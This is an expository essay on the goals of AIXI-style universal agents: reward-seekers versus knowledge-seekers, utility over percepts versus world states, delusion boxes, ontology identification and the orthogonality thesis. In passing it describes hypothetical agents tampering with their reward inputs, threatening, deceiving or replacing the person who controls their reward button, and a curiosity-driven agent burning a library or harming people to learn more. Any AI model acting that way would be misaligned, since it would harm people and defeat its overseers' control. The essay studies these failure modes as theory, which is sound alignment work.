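Suppose an observer finds an agent that has watched a screen of random patterns for 1,000 steps, receiving a reward of 0.2 at each step. A second screen beside it shows a still picture, and in the next room the agent would get 0.9 per step. At least three explanations fit this behavior.

An agent that keeps watching the first screen may be a Shannon KSA, which values each pattern because it is improbable. It may instead be a reward-seeker with a dogmatic prior, where π is "watch the first screen" and ε is 0.1. This agent is 91 percent sure that leaving leads to hell, so even if the ordinary part of its prior correctly predicts a reward of 0.9 next door, it values leaving at only about 0.08. Or the agent may maximize uπ for the same π, in which case it values neither the patterns nor the rewards.

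The observer can tell these explanations apart by changing the room. One way is to move the noise to the second screen and freeze the first. Another is to cut off the reward for watching while the noise continues.

| Situation | Shannon KSA | Reward-seeker with dogmatic prior | Policy-follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original room | Watches the first screen | Watches the first screen | Watches the first screen |
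| Noise moves to the second screen | Watches the second screen | Watches the first screen | Watches the first screen |
| Reward for watching stops | Watches the first screen | Goes to the next room | Watches the first screen |
| Both changes | Watches the second screen | Goes to the next room | Watches the first screen |

When its reward stops, the reward-seeker stays until it is convinced that the reward will not return, and leaves once it expects less than about 0.08 per step from staying. If it then finds a reward on the next screen, it knows that the threat was empty, and the threat will never again deter it from leaving a screen.

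Either change alone leaves two of the agents behaving alike, but the observer can tell all three apart by trying both. The same method distinguished reward-seeking from survival.

The method rules out these three explanations only as stated. A defender of the policy-following explanation could say that π was "watch whichever screen is noisy". A defender of the dogmatic prior could make the same revision and also choose a much smaller ε, so that even a long period without reward would not make the agent leave. For agents with a finite lifetime, let π be the complete policy of the Shannon KSA. Then a reward-seeker with a suitable prior and an agent that maximizes uπ will both do exactly what the KSA does, whatever happens in the room, so no change to the environment can distinguish the three.

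Stating either revised explanation, however, requires specifying π, and the shortest way to do that is probably to say that π is what a Shannon KSA would do. Each explanation then includes the one it was supposed to replace, plus a threat or a matching rule. An observer therefore has good reason to judge the simpler explanation better, but this does not prove that it is true.

A theorist with access to the agents' internals can test their goals better by changing their beliefs and leaving the room as it is. If an ordinary prior that predicts a reward of 0.9 next door replaces the dogmatic one, the reward-seeker leaves, since it stayed only because the dogmatic prior predicted a bad outcome if it left. If the Shannon KSA is given a prior that predicts every pattern on the screen, it stops watching and looks for something else it cannot predict. The policy-follower keeps watching under any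 prior, because its utility depends only on whether its actions match the policy.

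## Utility over percepts, histories and beliefs

AIXI and its variants probably have goals, but it is less clear what those goals are about. Someone who wants to own a diamond and someone who only wants to look at one may do the same things for years, even though different facts would satisfy them. For a universal agent, the relevant facts are whatever its utility function takes as input.

### What each utility function takes as input

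Each of Ring and Orseau's four agents uses a different part of the history, and two of them also use the prior, which is not in the history. The template does not show these differences because it has the same notation, u(h), for every utility function.

The reward-seeker uses the least of the history, since only the latest reward affects its utility. The goal-seeker's utility depends on all its observations so far, but not on its actions, so the delivery robot would get the same utility for its three images if somebody had carried it to the office.

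The prediction-seeker needs the prior to make its predictions, and the knowledge-seeker needs it to weigh the whole history, including the actions.

| Agent | What its utility depends on | Could another prior change the utility of the same history? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward | No |
| Goal-seeking | All observations so far | No |
| Prediction-seeking | The latest observation and the agent's own prediction of it | Yes |
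| Knowledge-seeking (square or Shannon) | The total weight of the environments consistent with the history | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking (information gain) | The agent's beliefs before and after the latest percept | Yes |

Knowledge-seeking utility depends on more than the agent's percepts. Suppose a lamp is on, and half of an agent's hypotheses, by weight, imply that a certain switch would turn it off. Seeing the lamp stay on rules out those hypotheses if the agent has pressed the switch, but rules out none if it has done nothing. The percept is the same in both cases, but it has value to the agent only in the first.

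The prior matters just as much. Suppose two agents open the same drawer and find a key, which the first had expected with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.1. The discovery is worth 0.3 to the first agent and 0.9 to the second on the square measure, or 0.51 bits and 3.32 bits on the Shannon measure.

So the template separates goals from beliefs less cleanly than it seems to. A theorist can change AIXI's prior without changing its utility function, but changing a knowledge-seeker's prior changes the utility of almost every history, unless the theorist keeps the old prior inside the utility function. Orseau regards this connection as an advantage. He told Muehlhauser that knowledge-seeking unifies epistemic rationality (roughly, skill at forming accurate beliefs) with instrumental rationality (skill at achieving goals).

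Still, it would be odd to say that the two agents at the drawer have different final goals. Both want to find out what they don't know, and they differ only in what they already know. Two equally curious students may borrow different books for the same reason. Agents can therefore share a final goal even if they assign different utilities to the same history.

The literature uses the term "utility agent" in two senses. Aslanides applies it to any agent whose utility function rates histories. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applies it to an agent whose utility function rates states of the world. That agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

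Σ B(s | a) · u(s)

where B(s | a) is the probability it gives to the state s if it takes action a. In that paper's example, a utility agent that plays chess tries to reach a winning position on the board, while a reward-seeking chess player tries to make its sensors report the maximum reward. An agent that rates histories falls somewhere between the two, and a thought experiment can show which of them it is closer to.

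### Two worlds with the same percepts

In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) asks how to build an agent that makes as much diamond as possible. He chose diamond because it is physically clear what counts as diamond. The article *ontology identification* defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

Suppose two programs, q₁ and q₂, generate worlds that differ only in a sealed cave on a distant planet. The cave contains a billion tons of diamond in q₁ and gravel in q₂. Nothing in the cave ever affects what the agent receives, so the two programs return the same percepts for every sequence of actions.

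Whatever policy the agent follows, it will have the same history in both worlds. Its utility depends only on that history, so every policy is worth as much in q₁ as in q₂. The agent can still have beliefs about which world is real. If q₁ is 3 bits shorter than q₂, the agent will always consider q₁ eight times as probable, because no percept can rule out only one of the two programs. But that belief doesn't affect its utility. A person who valued diamonds for their own sake would hope to be in q₁, but none of the four agents can prefer it.

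The KL-KSA's utility depends on its beliefs, including its beliefs about the cave. Suppose a drawer is equally likely to contain a key or a coin. The agent has four equally likely hypotheses in which the drawer contains the key, which differ only in what is in the cave, and one in which it contains the coin. The first four therefore have a probability of 1/8 each and the last has 1/2, which gives an entropy of 2 bits. If the agent finds the key, four equally likely hypotheses remain, so the entropy is still 2 bits and the information gain is 0. If it finds the coin, one hypothesis remains and the gain is 2 bits. With only one hypothesis for each object, the agent would gain 1 bit from either discovery.

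Hypotheses about the cave can thus change the utility of finding a key, but they can't change the agent's decisions, because the expected gain from opening the drawer is 1 bit either way. They also can't change the expected gain from any other plan, since it includes only what the percepts can reveal.

The test can also be posed as a choice between two buttons, where the agent is certain to receive the same percepts whichever it presses. Under one hypothesis, the left button fills the cave with diamonds, and under another, the right button does. A person who wanted more diamonds to exist would press the button that was more likely to work, but all four agents would be indifferent. A theorist could write a utility function that gives 1 for pressing the left button, but the agent's preference would then be about buttons rather than diamonds, because it would press the left one even if its prior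 strongly favored the hypothesis that the right one worked.

Some utility functions that depend on beliefs don't have this limitation. A theorist could define utility as the number of diamonds the agent expects to exist, given its history. Once the prior is fixed, this is a function of the history, and the agent would press the button it expects to lead to more diamonds. The knowledge-seeker is indifferent because its utility depends only on how far it has narrowed down its hypotheses, not on what the remaining hypotheses describe.

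A similar problem arises with anything that happens after an agent's last percept. Wyeth and Hutter allow utility functions to assign values to histories that end as well as to histories that go on forever, so a theorist can specify how bad it is for a history to end at a particular point. But suppose an agent has the same finite history in two worlds, and after it ends, the city around the agent flourishes in one world and burns down in the other. If utility depends only on what the agent did and received, both worlds get the same utility. People who buy life insurance for their children's sake care about this sort of difference.

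### The case that only the scoring differs

The two-worlds test supports an old complaint about AIXI. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argues that in the real world, reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward, and that this goal does not match human goals. Someone who wants diamonds can reward such an agent for making them, but its goal will still be the reward. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* makes a similar distinction between agents whose only goal is to maximize expected reward and agents whose utility function values states of affairs.

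In 2012, Anja Heinisch imagined AIXI's rewards as bars on a screen. AIXI tries to make the bars as high as possible without connecting them to any pattern in the environment that it is supposed to care about. If a man raises the bars by pushing a button, AIXI may threaten him, deceive him or replace him with someone else. Heinisch proposed replacing the rewards with a utility function that rates whole histories. The agent would then use the screen to learn about the things it was pursuing, rather than pursue the bars themselves.

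Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, replied that this does not really solve the problem, because the new utility function still depends on what the agent can see and not on what happens outside it. Mennen conceded that the change helps a little, because a history includes the agent's actions and the utility function could penalize any that looked like tampering with the inputs. But the penalties would have to be perfect, because the agent would exploit any gap in them.

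The article *ontology identification* traces the difficulty to AIXI's hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a program whose outputs predict the bits that will arrive from, say, a webcam, so a theorist knows what the outputs mean. But there is no general rule for finding the diamonds inside the program, even if it contains a model of every atom in the world. The article concludes that a theorist can only make AIXI maximize direct functions of its sensory input. If the function gives a high rating to pictures of diamonds, the agent might build a machine that takes over the webcam and shows it such pictures. LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* compares the world, as Solomonoff induction represents it, to "a sort of qualia factory", a mechanism for producing experiences. An agent that represents the world this way can have very specific preferences about its experiences without caring how they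 are produced.

A mathematical result seems to make the complaint stronger still. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, examine Richard Sutton's hypothesis that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing the expected sum of a number the agent receives. They define a goal as a set of preferences among histories, or among gambles whose outcomes are histories, and point out that this definition makes no reference to the environment. If the preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the usual conditions for rational choice under uncertainty, then some utility function represents them. A theorist can turn that function into a reward for each step:

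reward = u(history after the step) − u(history before the step)

These rewards sum to the utility of the whole history, apart from a constant. For the Shannon KSA, the reward at each step would be the increase in −log ρ(h), in bits. In this sense, each agent could be AIXI in front of Heinisch's screen, with the bars wired differently.

### Goals about one's own experience

This translation shows less than it appears to. AIXI's reward is part of its percepts, so anything that raises the number it perceives gives AIXI what it wants. In the translated version of the Shannon KSA, the reward is a number that a theorist calculates and the agent need never receive. Suppose a dial on the wall displays the agent's current utility, and somebody rigs it to always show the maximum. The agent may learn something the first time it looks at the dial, but it gains nothing from the high reading itself. Its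 utility function describes what it wants, which is not utility itself. Similarly, a generous woman is not selfish just because she always does what she prefers.

The two-worlds test doesn't show that the agents lack final goals, either. It shows what a goal is about, and a final goal can be solely about something internal to the agent, such as its own inputs. A hedonist, who values only her own pleasure, would not care about the cave, but pleasure is still her final goal. Her final goal also differs from that of someone who wants only to understand things, or only to have his expectations confirmed. (The comparison concerns only what the goals are about, since nothing in the theory implies that AIXI enjoys its rewards.)

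By this standard, even AIXI and the agent that maximizes 1 − r have different final goals, much as a hedonist differs from an ascetic who tries to avoid pleasure. But this difference is shallow, because the agents are identical except that one reads the reward signal in reverse. If the environment sent 1 − r wherever it now sends r, AIXI would behave as the other agent does now, except for the effect of a small change in which worlds its prior treats as simple.

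No such relabeling could turn AIXI into a knowledge-seeker. A reward of 1 is always worth 1 to AIXI, while the value of a percept to a knowledge-seeker depends on what it already knows. Bowling and colleagues provide a way to make this precise. They ask when a goal can be represented by rewards that depend only on the agent's latest experience, meaning one observation and one action. They prove that this is possible if and only if the preferences satisfy a fifth axiom as well as the usual four. For any experience t and any two histories A and B, the axiom implies that

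u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1. Putting the same experience in front of two histories may shrink the difference in value between them, but it can't reverse their order.

The Shannon KSA violates this axiom. In the room with the box and the drawer, finding the ring is worth 3.32 bits to the agent and finding the red ball is worth 1 bit, so it prefers the history in which it finds the ring. If it has already found the ring at the start of both histories, looking in the drawer again adds nothing, and the first history is worth 3.32 bits in total. The second is worth 4.32 bits, so the agent now prefers the second. No scheme of rewards for individual experiences can therefore represent this goal.

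The goal-seeker also violates the axiom. For the delivery robot, seeing the desk and then the parcel is worth 0, and so is seeing a blank wall twice. If it sees the office door first, the desk and the parcel complete the series and are worth 1, while the blank walls are still worth 0. The difference in value between the two histories has gone from 0 to 1, which the axiom forbids.

These agents therefore have different final goals, and some of the goals differ in much more than whether the agent tries to raise or lower the same number. But all the goals are about the agents' own inputs and beliefs, with one disputed exception.

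### Whether the knowledge-seeker cares about the world

The exception is the knowledge-seeker, which Ring and Orseau describe as "interested in every part of its environment". The papers that introduced the knowledge-seekers also describe their goals as about the world. Orseau wrote that his agent's goal was to explore its world entirely, and Orseau and colleagues wrote that the KL-KSA's goal was to gather as much information as possible about an unknown world. Wyeth and Hutter, however, say the square and Shannon agents have "an intrinsic desire for surprise", which sounds like a goal about the agent's own condition.

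A good argument supports Ring and Orseau's side. Knowledge is a relation between an agent and something else, since nobody can know that there is a key in the drawer unless there is one. The model fits this, because every deterministic hypothesis that the agent rules out is false. A knowledge-seeker can succeed only by bringing its beliefs closer to the truth about the world.

To test how far this interest goes, suppose a KL-KSA has found a library of 1,000 books. Each book is worth 1 bit to the agent, which has plenty of time and never forgets. If a fire breaks out before the agent has opened a book, it has a strong reason to put the fire out, because it could lose 1,000 bits. After it has read half of the books, it could lose 500, and after it has read them all, it could lose nothing. If it can also predict what the fire would look like, it won't do anything to save the building.

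The agent might even start the fire itself. Suppose it does not know exactly how the library would burn, and watching the fire would give it 5 bits of information. Its best plan is then to read every book before burning the library down, for a total of 1,005 bits, compared with 1,000 if it read the books and left the library standing.

Someone who cared about the library would want it to survive after she had finished with it, if only so that other people could use it. A knowledge-seeker with an unreliable memory might protect the books in case it needed to read them again. But this reason is instrumental, and it would disappear if the agent had good copies.

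The library example shows that needing contact with the world is different from caring how the world is. An agent needs contact with the world if it does worse when percepts it makes itself replace those from outside. It cares how the world is if it can prefer one state of the world to another even when its own percepts and knowledge would be the same in both. The delusion box tests only for the first property. The knowledge-seeker has that property, at least when noise can't mislead it, and Ring and Orseau are right that this sets it apart from the other three agents. But it lacks the second, because it prefers some worlds to others, such as an unread library to an empty warehouse, only when it can learn more in them.

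Either property can also occur without the other. A woman who gives money to protect a glacier that she will never visit cares about the glacier but does not need to see it. The knowledge-seeker is more like a tourist who wants to see the glacier before it melts, and who needs contact with it but may not mind what happens to it after the holiday.

This distinction also matters for a hopeful prediction by Schmidhuber, whose curiosity learning resembles the Shannon KSA. In a 2017 interview with The Hindu, *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*, he predicted that intelligent machines would find people interesting. According to *Taking the AI's Perspective*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he has argued that AI will by default be fascinated by humans and protective of them. The library example gives a reason to doubt the step from fascination to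 protection. A knowledge-seeker would protect people only as long as it expected to learn more that way. People do new things every day, so they might hold its interest for much longer than a shelf of books, but it could also learn a great deal from experiments that harmed them.

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes a kind of learning in which the agent does not perceive its reward but could estimate it at any time by performing an experiment, which may take significant resources. The reward is no longer a function of what the agent has observed, though it is still tied to what the agent could observe. Such an agent could value the diamonds in a vault it never opens, if it could open the vault and count them. It would still be indifferent to the cave, because no experiment can reveal what is there. To make an agent prefer q₁ to q₂, a theorist has to apply the utility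 function to the programs themselves.

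## Universal agents with goals about the world

AIXI uses the programs in its prior only to predict its percepts. Mennen and Hibbard each proposed agents whose utility also depends on what else those programs compute, so that the agents can value things they never observe.

### Moving utility inside the sum

In AIXI's formula, the rewards stand in front of the sum over programs. They depend only on percepts, and all the programs in the sum return the same percepts. In *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, Mennen points out that the rewards can just as well go inside the sum:

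[rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ 2^−ℓ(q) = Σ [rₖ + … + rₘ] · 2^−ℓ(q)

This changes no decisions, but on the right the rewards appear once for each program. Mennen then replaces them with a utility function U that takes the program and the agent's actions as input:

aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ Σ U(q, a) · 2^−ℓ(q)

Here a stands for all the agent's actions up to step m. U doesn't need the percepts as a separate input, because the program and the actions together determine everything that happens, including what the agent perceives. Mennen assumes that U is bounded, since otherwise the sum might not converge.

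Suppose the ground under an agent contains a diamond with probability 0.6. The agent has one step, in which it can either dig or paint a diamond on its camera lens. One utility function gives 1 if the camera shows a diamond. Another gives 1 if the agent has dug up a diamond, meaning that the program q has a diamond in the ground and the action is to dig.

| Action | Utility over observations | Utility over the world |
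|---|---|---|
| Dig | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Paint the lens | 1 | 0 |

An agent with the second utility function also predicts that painting the lens will give it a picture of a diamond. It doesn't value the picture, because the ground is still undisturbed in every program in its sum.

The formula does have a limitation. The last sum includes only programs that return a percept at every step up to m, so a program that stops earlier counts as if its utility were 0. Suppose a machine would produce a ton of diamonds but put an end to the agent's percepts. Someone who wanted diamonds to exist might switch it on anyway, but Mennen's agent would give those diamonds no value. A theorist can avoid this by rating each policy π directly. If w(q) is the weight 2^−ℓ(q), then

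value of π = Σ w(q) · U(q, a)

where a now stands for the actions that π takes in the world of q, and the sum includes programs that stop. If no program stops early, the best policy is the same as in Mennen's formula.

### Utility from a learned model

Hibbard got the idea for his proposal by thinking about his dogs. They were out of sight, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he judged from this mental model that they were reasonably happy. Since he cares about the dogs and not about how they look to him, he has a reason to avoid delusions that would make his model less accurate.

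His agent first spends a training period learning about its environment. It then adopts the single program q₀ that best explains its history, taking into account both the program's prior weight and the probability that the program gives to the history. The program can be stochastic, so the same history may be compatible with many different sequences z of internal states. The utility of a history is an average over them:

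u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q₀) · u₀(h, z)

In Hibbard's first example, the environment has three true-or-false variables, s, r and v. At every step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new value of s is true if exactly one of r and v was true at the previous step, except that with probability 0.01 the value is flipped. The agent observes s and v but can overwrite both observations, so it has a delusion box. Its utility is 1 whenever its action matches r, which it never observes.

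As long as the agent keeps watching, it knows r, because r is the value of s it saw one step earlier. It gets a utility of 1 at every step. If it overwrites its observations, it has to extrapolate from the last ones it saw, and the random changes to s gradually make its predictions less accurate. After about 70 steps it would match r only 72 percent of the time, and in the long run it would do no better than chance. Hibbard proves that the agent never overwrites its observations. He notes that this depends on the randomness, because in a deterministic environment an agent with an accurate model could predict everything without continuing to observe.

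In the second example, the agent does observe the variable s, which keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent gets a utility of 1 if its previous action matches the current value of s. It can be sure of succeeding on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, so its average utility is 0.875. If it always overwrites its observation, the average falls to 0.5.

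If the agent's action had to match its observation of s instead of s itself, the agent could make the box show whatever matched its previous action, and it would get a utility of 1 at every step. The two utility functions give the same result whenever the box is off, so a designer who tested the agent only under normal conditions couldn't tell which one it had.

The agent has to learn its model, so its designer can't refer to r by name. The utility function has to contain a description instead, such as "the environment variable that is not observed", and the agent looks for something in its model that fits. If nothing fits, or several things do, the agent may fail. Hibbard expects the method to work for agents that people design for the physical world, where a description might identify a man called John Smith and the state of his health. It can't work if the designer knows nothing about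 the environment, but he thinks any other utility function would also have problems in that case. Even a reward signal is useful only if something in the environment reliably indicates what the agent should do.

Hibbard's agent relies on a single program, which makes it easier to compute than Mennen's but also overconfident. Suppose a program with a diamond in the ground has a probability of 0.51, and a program without one has 0.49. Mennen's agent values digging at 0.51, while Hibbard's agent adopts the first program, values digging at 1, and would give up a guaranteed utility of 0.9 to dig.

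### Any continuous utility over histories

Hibbard's agent uses its model to calculate a utility for each history. Wyeth and Hutter leave open where the utilities come from and consider how general a utility function over histories can be. Their agent gives one number to a complete history, not a separate number to each step, so it doesn't need a horizon function. It chooses

the policy π that maximizes the expected value of u(h)

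where h is the complete history that π leads to, and the expectation uses a universal prior. Histories can be finite or infinite.

The function u has to be continuous. This means that for any infinite history, the highest and lowest utilities among all histories that share its first n steps must both approach its own utility as n grows. For example, a sum of rewards between 0 and 1, with a weight of 1/2 for the first reward, 1/4 for the second and so on, is continuous because the rewards after step n can add at most 2^−n.

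Continuity rules out cases where policies get better and better without any of them being the best. Take a sequence of policies whose values approach the highest possible limit. The agent has only finitely many actions, so infinitely many of these policies must start with the same action. Of those, infinitely many must also respond in the same way to every possible first percept, and the same is true at each later step. These shared choices make up a single policy. For any number of steps, infinitely many policies in the sequence agree with it for that long. If u is continuous, policies that agree for long enough have almost the same value, so the value of this policy must equal the limit.

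The argument fails for Wyeth and Hutter's button, which gives a single reward of 1 − 1/t. The choices shared by the policies "press at step 1", "press at step 2" and so on make up the policy "never press", which is worth 0. Mennen had already described essentially the same problem in 2012, and suggested that an agent could start by choosing a policy within some tiny ε of the limit. Another solution is to penalize delay. If the reward also shrank by 10 percent with each step of delay, pressing very late would be worth almost as little as never pressing. The utility function would then be continuous, and the agent would do best to press at step 4, for a utility of about 0.55.

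Wyeth and Hutter also have to decide what it means when the probabilities of the next percept add up to less than 1. In one of their examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the percepts have a 1/2 probability of stopping before the reward arrives. The rewards have weights of 1/2, 1/4 and so on. If the agent treats the end of its percepts as death, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next and having the agent assume the worst. The lowest reward in this environment is 1, so always choosing action 2 is now worth 4/3, and the agent prefers it. A utility function over programs could sometimes avoid the choice between death and ignorance, because a program may go on computing a world after its last percept.

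Wyeth and Hutter say their work subsumes Mennen's and Hibbard's agents. This is not quite true of Mennen's, because his condition requires continuity only in the agent's actions, separately for each program. Suppose an agent's first action decides which of two valleys it will live in forever, and its only goal is that it never rains there. Its best policy is to choose the valley where rain is less likely. Mennen's condition allows this goal, because within any one program only the first action matters. But no finite dry spell guarantees that it will never rain, so the corresponding utility function over histories is not continuous.

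### Turning a goal about the world into a goal about histories

If an agent has a finite lifetime, a utility function over histories can reproduce any goal about the world. Heinisch (2013), in *Save the princess*, proves that the two kinds of utility function have the same expressive power. For deterministic programs, the derivation is short. It starts from the value of a policy:

value of π = Σ w(q) · U(q, a)

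Group the programs according to the complete history that each one produces with π. All the programs in a group share the same actions and percepts, and their combined weight is ρ(h). Let the utility of the history be the weighted average of U over the group:

u(h) = [Σ w(q) · U(q, a)] / ρ(h)

Multiplying u(h) by ρ(h) gives the group's contribution to the original sum. Adding up the groups therefore gives

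value of π = Σ ρ(h) · u(h)

where the sum runs over the histories that π can produce. Which programs are consistent with h depends only on the actions and percepts in h, so u(h) is the same whatever policy led to h. An agent that maximizes u thus ranks all policies in the same order as one that maximizes U. The conversion also works in reverse. Given any u, a theorist can let U(q, a) be the utility of the history that q produces in response to a.

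In the diamond example, the converted function gives 1 to the history "dig, see a diamond" and 0 to both "dig, see gravel" and "paint, see a diamond". Digging is still worth 0.6 and painting is still worth 0. A function of observations alone would have to give the same utility to both histories in which the agent sees a diamond, so the conversion works only if histories include actions. Hibbard makes the same point about his own agent. If its actions did not affect u(h), it could not take into account that some of them would prevent it from seeing the environment.

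The averages matter more when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose the ground contains a diamond with probability 0.6, a piece of glass with probability 0.1 and nothing with probability 0.3, and the camera can't distinguish glass from diamond. A sparkling stone is then a diamond with probability 0.6/0.7, so "dig, see a sparkling stone" has a utility of about 0.86. The agent assigns probability 0.7 to seeing one if it digs, so the expected utility of digging is again 0.6.

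The converted utility function therefore depends on the prior. Suppose the theorist gives the agent a new prior, in which the probabilities of diamond and glass are 0.3 and 0.4, and offers it a guaranteed utility of 0.5 for not digging. An agent with the utility function U values digging at 0.3 and accepts the offer. If the agent instead keeps the utility function over histories that was computed from the old prior, it values digging at 0.7 × 0.86, or about 0.6, and digs. Ordinary learning doesn't cause this problem, because new evidence is part of the history.

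Dividing by ρ(h) also makes the converted function harder to compute, since no program can compute ρ exactly. For this reason, Heinisch tentatively prefers to keep a separate utility function for each environment.

The conversion also assumes that the history is accurate, which is true by definition in the template. Suppose instead that the agent could paint its lens and then replace its memory of painting with a memory of digging. This plan is worth 1 under a utility function that takes the remembered history as input, but 0 under U, which takes the agent's real actions. A goal about the world and its converted version could therefore lead to different behavior in environments like Orseau and Ring's, which can rewrite an agent's memory.

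A cruder kind of utility function over histories also makes painting the lens pointless. According to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, if some deterministic policy reliably performs a task, a designer can use a function that gives reward only as long as the agent follows that policy. This is essentially uπ, and it requires the designer to know the right policy already. With U, the designer specifies only what counts as success, and the agent finds the policy.

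### Finding diamonds in a program

Specifying success is still very difficult, because U has to work for every program in the prior. Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, writes that the "really hard question" is how to recognize and describe the patterns people value. She considers this strictly harder than specifying rewards, because the designer has to answer the question in advance. Wyeth, in *AIXI with general utility functions*, doesn't expect a safe and useful utility function to be easy to write.

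The difficulty also limits what the theorists have shown about delusion boxes. Mennen writes that an agent with the utility function U is in no danger of wireheading, and Heinisch proves that an agent with a well-specified utility function will not build a delusion box. But her proof assumes that the designers have identified every environment where an action amounts to building one and have given it a utility of 0. The title of her article refers to designers who want their agent to rescue a damsel in distress but fail to foresee that it is much more likely to save a princess by playing Super Mario.

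In an extreme example from Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a program simulates a large universe in which a superintelligent civilization evolves, and gets the civilization to predict the agent's next percept. To count the diamonds in the agent's own surroundings, U would have to find the civilization in the program and decode its thoughts. This would succeed only if the civilization had worked out the number of diamonds.

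A designer could instead restrict the prior to programs that are easy to read. Arbital describes a hypothetical agent, AIXI-atomic, that considers only universes made of classical atoms. Every hypothesis represents atoms in the same format, so U can count the diamonds. But real atoms have parts, and quantum experiments would eventually rule out the more natural hypotheses. The simplest one left would be a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent's webcam shows. AIXI-atomic would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside the computer, and it is not obvious what it would do in ours.

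This looks like a false belief, but it could equally be a strange preference. Arbital points out that an agent would behave the same way if it considered universes made of quarks possible but gave them all the same utility. In either case, such universes don't affect which action is best.

A goal can also lose its meaning when an agent replaces its model of the world. An agent that has learned classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, it can't tell which states satisfy the goal. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He notes that AIXI avoids such crises because the set of possible percepts stays the same whatever model it uses, but he finds this approach unsatisfactory because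 the people who build an agent care about its effects on the environment.

His alternative is to match each state in the new model with the states in the old one that behave most like it, and to transfer their utilities. In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. A computer search matched the ends of the two corridors and divided the new middle location about equally between the two old inner ones. The right end therefore kept its utility of 1, and every other location had 0.

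This is an easy case, because the agent can recognize the right end by sight in both models. If its goal had been to stand in the second location from the left, the same matching would have given the new second location a utility of 1 and the middle one about 0.5. The agent would regard standing in the middle as about half a success, although nothing in its original goal implied this. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models.

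A more flexible possibility is a language that can describe a very wide range of environments but makes objects and causes easy to find. Hibbard's two examples use a language like this, with explicit variables and effects on one another. Arbital suggests that an agent with such a language could identify diamonds as the causes of pictures of diamonds. But the paint on the lens also causes such a picture, so the designer would still have to specify which causes count. The simplest description of the world might also be a simulation of some other program, which would hide the diamonds again.

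Even if U could find every diamond in every program, the programs might be wrong. A reader of *Save the princess* objects that if the real world is at least as complex as the agent, none of the agent's programs will represent it exactly. The agent will have to use approximations, weighted by how well they predict percepts, and a program can predict percepts well without containing the right number of diamonds. For example, a program might generate places only when the agent reaches them, as some video games do. It could leave the inside of a mountain undefined until the agent started to dig, and U would have to decide how many diamonds the undefined part contained.

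A commenter on the Arbital page argues that the problem is an artifact of the diamond example, which tempts people to write a model of the world by hand. The commenter says an agent that has learned from its perceptions what a programmer is could use the same method to find programmers under a new theory of physics. This is a reasonable objection to AIXI-atomic, whose designer fixes the format of every hypothesis in advance. But the method would also have to distinguish programmers from convincing pictures of them, and the commenter accepts that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem.

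### What is left of the contrast

The conversion shows that a utility function over histories can represent a goal about diamonds, so the template doesn't limit agents to goals about their own percepts. However, the utility functions Ring and Orseau chose for their four agents never make an agent prefer one of two worlds that give it the same percepts.

A better way to compare goals is to change the prior. Suppose one prior makes an agent certain that a drawer contains a key, and another makes it certain that the drawer contains a coin. Under either prior, a knowledge-seeker has nothing to learn from the drawer, so it is indifferent between opening it and leaving it shut. Under an equal mixture of the two priors, opening the drawer yields 1 bit of information, so the agent opens it. No utility function U(q, a) that stays the same under all three priors can produce this behavior. To make the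 agent indifferent under the first two priors, U would have to give both actions the same utility within each world, and the agent would then be indifferent under the mixture too.

No fixed U fits the prediction-seeker either. When it is certain of the drawer's contents, it doesn't care whether the drawer is opened, but under the mixture it prefers to leave the drawer shut because it might predict the contents wrongly. Both agents' goals therefore concern how their beliefs relate to the world, and can't be reduced to a preference for some worlds over others.

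The reward-seeker and the goal-seeker do fit a fixed U. An agent's reward depends only on the program and the agent's actions, so U(q, a) can be the total reward. In this respect AIXI is more like an agent that wants diamonds than like a knowledge-seeker. AIXI and the diamond-seeking agent both have preferences about what happens in the program, but AIXI's preferences are only about the program's output.

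The difference between rewards and diamonds is still large in practice. In the painted lens example, it determines whether the agent digs at all. It also affects how hard each goal is to specify. A program's output is the only part a theorist can always find, however the program works, so "the reward in the latest percept" has a clear meaning in every program. Nobody has yet found an equally general way to specify diamonds.

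## The argument from universal agents to the orthogonality thesis

In a draft of *General Purpose Intelligence* posted online in 2012, Armstrong wrote that AIXI is better at reaching its goals than any other agent, up to a constant, and that its methods work for any utility function. He concluded that the orthogonality thesis "seems trivially true" for ideal agents. If so, specifying a utility function is enough to describe a perfectly intelligent agent that pursues it.

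One reader replied that AIXI can maximize only a reward that arrives through its senses, and that giving it a utility function over the environment would mean rewriting much of the agent. Armstrong thanked the reader for the correction. In the published 2013 version, he says instead that any measurable goal can be paired with a reward signal. The agent gets a reward for bringing about the states of the world that the goal calls for, and AIXI's methods work for any reward signal.

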